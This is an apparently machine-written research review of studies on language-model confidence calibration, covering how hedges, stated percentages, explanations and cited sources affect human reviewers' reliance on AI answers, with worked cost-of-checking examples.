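The researchers also found features, or patterns of activity inside the model, that pushed it towards words such as "might". Strengthening 20 of these features corrected 32 of 34 overconfident sentences and 30 of 82 definite answers that should have been "I don't know", but only one of 241 numerical confidence ratings. The wording and the decision to abstain therefore share a mechanism that has almost no effect on the ratings.

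Mazzaccara and colleagues count every 5 on an unsettled puzzle as overconfidence. But the model gave its rating without first writing an answer, so it is unclear which answer the rating was for. A 5 was a mistake if the answer was "yes", but correct if it was "the clues do not settle it". The 80% may therefore include some cases in which a 5 correctly expressed certainty that the clues did not settle the puzzle, though a small model may also simply default to 5. To find out, the researchers would have to ask the model for an answer and a rating together.

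Other signals of confidence can also disagree. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) describes a question that DeepSeek-V3.1 answered correctly and consistently over repeated attempts, while hedging with "I think" and "not completely confident". In *Not One Belief* (2026), calibration improved on one measure and worsened on another after a user tried to talk a model into changing its answer. The calibration error of the model's stated confidence number fell from 50 to 38 points, but the error of a measure based on the probabilities of the answer's words rose from 23 to 41.

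The format of the question also affects how models report confidence. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), language models explained what the output of their own risk-prediction code represented and then rated their confidence. In 331 cases a model answered "N/A" when asked for a percentage but chose a level of confidence when offered categories. A team that collected only categories would have missed these "N/A" answers, which may have marked the question as inapplicable.

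A written explanation may not account for the number either. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) removed news articles from the prompts of an 8-billion-parameter model trained for forecasting. In 23% of the cases where this changed the forecast most, the written reasoning did not change to match. Small programs that read the model's internal activity gave better-calibrated confidence than the model's own statements. But those programs, too, learned to predict whether a forecast was correct, so their output measures confidence in the answer.

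### What the number seems to follow

Confidence influences what models do. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave models multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. Raising an internal confidence signal in Google's Gemma 3 made it abstain less often, and lowering the signal had the opposite effect. The researchers told the models that some questions might have no correct option, but every question had one. Abstaining was therefore never the right verdict, so the experiment can't show whether a model could be confident in abstaining.

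In a later study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked models to answer a question and rate their confidence. Kumaran told each model only afterwards that it could show its answer to a user or say "I don't know" instead. In four models that did not reason before answering, the stated percentages predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was correct, with a median difference in AUROC of 0.20. The median difference was only 0.02 for the probabilities that the models gave to the answer options. In four reasoning models, stated confidence also followed the decision more closely than it followed correctness.

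This could happen even if the number only estimated correctness, because a model might withhold every answer whose number fell below some threshold. To test that explanation, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities could account for. What remained still predicted the decision but barely predicted correctness. The number therefore seems partly to reflect how readily the model commits to an answer. If so, a model could put a high number beside "undetermined" because it readily gives that verdict, whatever the chance that the claim is true.

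A model's confidence in an answer also depends on whether the answer seems to come from the user or from the model itself. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models rated all four options of multiple-choice questions separately. Only one option can be right, so the ratings should add up to 100%. The totals averaged between 135% and 243% when the answer seemed to come from the user, and between 198% and 315% when it seemed to come from the model, depending on the confidence measure.

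### An experiment that would test the separation

None of these studies directly tests whether calibration training on definite answers makes a model confuse its confidence in a verdict with the likelihood of a claim. A test could start with box puzzles, because both the correct verdict and the exact chance that the claim is true are known. Researchers would train three copies of one model with the same reward on the same number of puzzles.

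| Training puzzles | What the answer key contains |
|---|---|
| Only puzzles that the clues settle | The box |
| Settled and unsettled puzzles | The box in every case, even if the clues don't reveal it |
| Settled and unsettled puzzles | The box, "undetermined", or the exact chance, depending on the question |

Afterwards, each copy would answer new questions, including some about software, giving a verdict, the chance that the claim is true and the chance that the verdict is right. The questions should vary these two chances independently. For example, if the clues in a short puzzle leave two equally likely boxes, the claim "it is in the blue box" has a 50% chance of being true, and the verdict "undetermined" is almost certainly right. The verdict is harder to get right if the puzzle comes with twenty pages of text that may contain another clue. If that clue is equally likely to point to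 either box, a model that can't find it should still give the claim 50%, but should be less confident in "undetermined".

Researchers could also ask readers how settled each response sounds, and check whether the internal features behind "might" affect either number. If the argument about definite answers is right, the copy trained with "undetermined" in its answer key should separate the two numbers better than the other two copies. If all three do equally well, the models probably learned the difference from human writing, and a developer would only need to ask for both numbers.

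## How reviewers use a stated confidence

Even a well-calibrated probability helps reviewers only if it improves their choices about what to check. Many experiments measure whether people trust an AI system or agree with it. But greater trust can lead people to accept more of the system's errors, so we need a separate standard for good decisions.

### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose checking an output carries a loss of 1 unit and always finds any error, while accepting an error carries a loss of 4. If an output has probability *p* of being correct, accepting it unchecked has an expected loss of 4(1 − *p*). This is more than 1 when *p* is below 75%, so the reviewer should check the output in that case.

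Suppose a system calls 1,000 outputs "likely" to be correct, and 650 of them are. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 83% expects to lose 0.68 units on each accepted output, which is less than the 1 unit a check uses. That reader accepts them all and loses 1,400 units on the 350 errors, whereas checking everything would have used 1,000. A reader who takes the word to mean 70% is also wrong about the true rate but checks everything, because 70%, like the true 65%, is below the 75% threshold for accepting an output unchecked.

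Real checks miss some errors. If a check finds a share *s* of all errors, it is worthwhile only when *p* is below 1 − 1/(4s). For example, if checks find 80% of errors, the threshold drops from 75% to about 69%. For outputs that are right 65% of the time, a check has to find at least 71% of the errors to be worthwhile.

### What readers infer from an explanation

Chatbots usually give an answer and an explanation without a probability, so readers have to estimate one from the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well 301 people in the United States could do this. Each participant saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.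 The researchers also calculated each model's own confidence from its word probabilities, but didn't show it to the participants.

In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' ordinary explanations. The models' own confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78, while the readers' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than guessing. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. They also found a calibration gap, meaning that the readers' estimates were further from the models' actual accuracy than the models' own confidence was. On the multiple-choice questions, readers mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

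The choice of questions may explain part of the calibration gap. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Readers couldn't know that the set was unusually hard. But this doesn't explain why readers were so poor at telling which answers were wrong.

In the second experiment, another 179 people saw explanations that differed in length and began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version, of about 9 words, gave only the answer and the statement of confidence. Readers gave higher estimates when the model sounded surer. They also gave higher estimates when the explanation was longer, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54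 for long explanations and 0.57 for the 9-word version, and the statistical analysis favoured no real difference between them. A longer explanation therefore makes reviewers more likely to accept an answer, whether it is right or wrong.

Steyvers and colleagues tested the effect of better wording by keeping only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's own confidence. Both gaps narrowed, but the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Across these experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Participants could tell which answers were doubtful but didn't know enough to correct them. A reviewer who can run a proper check is in a better position, because they can spend their time on the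 doubtful answers.

Explanations also failed to improve decisions in a newer experiment, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026). Participants answered 37.0% of the questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. After also seeing an explanation, they were more confident but got 48.8% right. The researchers had told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past. If it did as well on these questions, participants trusted it too little and would have scored much higher by accepting all its answers.

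### Hedges that made people more careful

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hedges reduce reliance on wrong answers. It gave 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on half of the questions. One of these groups saw no hedges, another saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…" on half of the answers, and the last saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems…". Participants could follow the links in an answer or search the internet.

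| Group | Agreed with the AI | Wish to use it (1–5) | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 3.25 | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 2.91 | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 3.36 | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | – | 74.2% |

(The group without AI never saw the system's answers, so its figure shows how often people gave the same answer on their own.)

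Of the three groups that used the AI, the group that saw first-person hedges gave the most accurate answers but was the least keen to use it again. A company that judged the hedges by user satisfaction would have removed them. The changes for impersonal hedges were not statistically significant.

Kim and colleagues assigned the hedges to answers at random, so whether an answer was hedged was unrelated to whether it was right. The hedges therefore seem to have helped by making people more careful, which was worthwhile because the system was wrong half the time. With a system that is right 95% of the time, the same hedges would mostly cause unnecessary checks.

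Hedges also reduced reliance on correct answers. When the AI was wrong, people who saw a first-person hedge were right 52.0% of the time, compared with 43.6% when the same group saw unhedged answers. When the AI was right, the hedge lowered their accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%. Impersonal hedges had larger effects in both directions, raising accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong and lowering it from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right. These figures come from an exploratory analysis, so they are less certain than the main results.

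Readers also inferred different reasons for doubt from the two kinds of hedge. When asked why the system sounded unsure, 20.7% of those who saw first-person hedges mentioned the system's limitations, compared with 7.4% of those who saw impersonal ones. Those who saw impersonal hedges more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question (51.5%, compared with 41.3%). "I'm not sure" sounds more like low confidence in the answer, while "it's not clear" sounds more like a claim that the matter is unsettled. A reviewer who reads "it's not clear" may decide that no check could settle the question, even if the system had failed to find the right file.

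### Strong wording in four languages

Small differences in wording can greatly change how much people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists percentages for dozens of phrases, apparently the share of people who would rely on an answer that begins with each one. They range from 0% for "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" to 100% for "I know it's". The share is 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's", although most writers would treat the two as synonyms. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so part of that gap may be due to chance.

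Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, studied how reliance varies between languages. They recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese, and showed them 30 hard geography questions in that language and 30 in English. Participants saw only the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's…", and chose between relying on the answer and looking it up, which is close to a reviewer's decision. Since nobody saw the answer, only the wording could influence the choice.

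The researchers separately measured how often language models were wrong on exam questions when they used strong wording, meaning phrases that express near certainty.

| Language | People who relied on strong wording | GPT-4o wrong when strongly worded | Llama 3.1 8B wrong when strongly worded |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 38% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 63% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 77% |
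| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 70% |

Rathi and colleagues multiply the rate of reliance by the rate of error to get the chance that someone relies on a strongly worded answer that is wrong. For GPT-4o, the chance is 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. The calculation combines geography questions with exam questions, so it is only a rough estimate of what would happen in practice.

A high rate of reliance can be reasonable. If an accepted error is four times as bad as the effort of a check, people should rely on any answer with less than a 25% chance of being wrong. By that standard, they should accept all of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers in this table and check all of Llama's. The participants could not make that distinction because they judged phrases without knowing which model had produced them. A reader needs to know how often a particular system's answers have been right when they were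 worded "I am certain".

GPT-4o used weak wording in most of its Japanese answers (59%), but this didn't protect Japanese readers from overreliance. Participants relied more on Japanese wording than on English wording at every level of strength. They seem to have discounted hedges that are a normal part of polite Japanese. Rathi and colleagues also point out that people tend to rely on plain statements even more than on strongly worded ones, so readers don't treat an answer with no stated confidence as neutral.

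### Physicians and cited sources

Professional reviewers often judge an answer by its sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology made 736 decisions. They first answered each question alone. They then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones.

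The sources were useful for deciding which answers to trust. When most of the physicians who rated a question found at least one supporting source, the AI's answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they didn't. If accepting a wrong answer is four times as bad as having to check an answer, a reviewer should accept the first group of answers and check the second.

But physicians also gave up correct answers more often when they thought a source supported the AI. In 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one. Physicians kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no supporting source, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a source supported the AI. These numbers are small, and the experiment didn't vary the support at random. Physicians who already found the AI's answer convincing may have read its sources more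 generously, so the sources may not have caused all of the changes.

The study tested citations, not stated probabilities. Citations show a reviewer what an answer is based on, which makes them closer to analytic confidence. The result suggests that reviewers use such information but need to check whether the source supports the claim.

### Showing doubt about each step or word

A single percentage for a long answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested more detailed displays with 192 graduates in the United States who had no medical jobs. The participants answered eight medical questions with help from a language model that was right on half of them. One group saw no indication of uncertainty, and a second saw one percentage for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer,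 with a percentage for each argument, and a fourth saw doubtful words highlighted in red.

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| One percentage | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Percentage for each argument | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Highlighted words | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. Highlighting doubtful words made people agree with the AI more often. The diagram of arguments made people less sure of their own answers, but they checked less. They followed the AI's links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group shown no uncertainty, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%.

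Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram made people feel able to judge the answer without outside sources. Checking less with the same accuracy could save effort, but with only 48 people in each group, the experiment can't rule out a drop in accuracy of several percentage points. The displays also differed in appearance and in how the researchers calculated the uncertainty, so the level of detail may not be the only cause.

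### Comparing the formats

The 1,000 outputs from the review rule show how useful each format could be. This table assumes that all the numbers are well calibrated and that a check finds every error.

| What the reviewer sees | Best choice given that information | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| "Likely", read as 83% | Accept all | 1,400 |
| "Likely (55–80%)", read as about 67% | Check all | 1,000 |
| "65%" on every output | Check all | 1,000 |
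| "85%" on 500 outputs and "45%" on the other 500 | Accept the first 500 and check the rest | 800 |
| A sentence on the source of doubt that halves the cost of each check | Check all | 500 |

In the fourth row, the 75 errors in the first 500 outputs cost 300 units, and checking the other outputs costs 500. Replacing "likely" with "65%" prevents a misreading, but the further saving comes from giving different outputs different numbers.

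A phrase alone is the weakest format. Steyvers and colleagues show that readers respond to wording that follows the model's confidence, but the reliance studies show how much the response varies with the exact phrase and the language. In experiments on human reports, putting numbers in the sentence brought readers much closer to the intended probability, and adding the official phrase to a numerical range made no measurable difference. None of the experiments on AI output described here compares a phrase, a number and the two together, so the case for numbers rests mainly on the research with human reports. The direct evidence on AI output is mixed. Kim and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and others in which displaying an AI's numerical confidence improved people's performance, but the single percentage in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment did not.

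A range works best when it fits the individual case. If the system's estimate is 78%, accepting is the right choice, but a reader who sees "likely (55–80%)" and takes the middle of the range will do an unnecessary check.

The last row of the table depends on the system identifying the actual source of its uncertainty, such as a file it could not open. Checking only that file is quicker but may miss errors elsewhere. At half the price of a full check, it still costs less overall than fully checking every output if it finds at least 64% of the errors.

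The experimental evidence for naming the source of doubt is mixed. Duke found that naming the source brought readers' approval of military operations closer to the analysts' confidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of an AI's uncertainty, explanations of its verdict and no explanation, with about 208 participants. The type of explanation made no difference to how much participants said they relied on the AI or to their confidence in their decisions, which averaged 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 on a seven-point scale. Participants were more confident when the AI was more certain, whatever explanation they saw. These measures don't show whether an explanation would save a reviewer time by leading them to the right file.

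The evidence best supports giving each output its own confidence number, followed by a short sentence on what is missing and how to check it. A long explanation may raise reviewers' trust without helping them tell good outputs from bad ones.

### Does a displayed number invite deference?

A precise number may look like the result of a careful calculation and discourage people from checking. Meyer and colleagues warn that users may trust such a number too much even if the system is well calibrated on average. The evidence on numbers is limited. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, showing a single percentage did not make people agree with the AI more often. But people who saw percentages in a diagram made fewer outside checks, so how a system displays its numbers may matter.

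A record of past results on the same kind of task shows reviewers whether they can trust the stated confidence, as long as the request for confidence is always worded the same way. Reviewers also need a clear rule for using the record. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, yet only about 49% of their final answers were correct.

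If reviewers check only outputs with low stated confidence, the record will be misleading because they will miss errors in the rest. In a small test by Meyer and colleagues, a model wrote 100 claims about 20 people and gave a confidence for each. Five claims contradicted the subjects' Wikipedia articles, and their average stated confidence was 83%, well above the 75% threshold. Accepting everything would still have been sensible. For the 88 claims that the articles confirmed or contradicted, it would have meant a loss of 20 units from the five false ones, compared with 88 units for checking them all. But reviewers could learn that errors were this rare only by checking high-confidence claims.

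Random checks solve this problem with little loss. Suppose a system gives each of 1,000 outputs a 90% chance of being correct, and the reviewer checks 100 of them at random. If the 90% is accurate, about 10 of the 100 will be wrong. Checking them uses 100 units and prevents 40 units of damage, a net loss of 60. If the true rate is 65%, about 35 will be wrong, far too many to be explained by chance. Finding those errors prevents 140 units of damage, and the reviewer learns that it is better to check the other 900 outputs, which uses 900 units, than to accept them and lose about 1,260.

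A team can run its own test for deference by hiding the number on a random half of its outputs. It then needs to check a random sample of the outputs reviewers accepted in each half to estimate how many errors they missed. If showing the number increases the total loss from time spent checking and errors accepted, the team should change or remove the display, even if reviewers say they trust the system more when they see the number.
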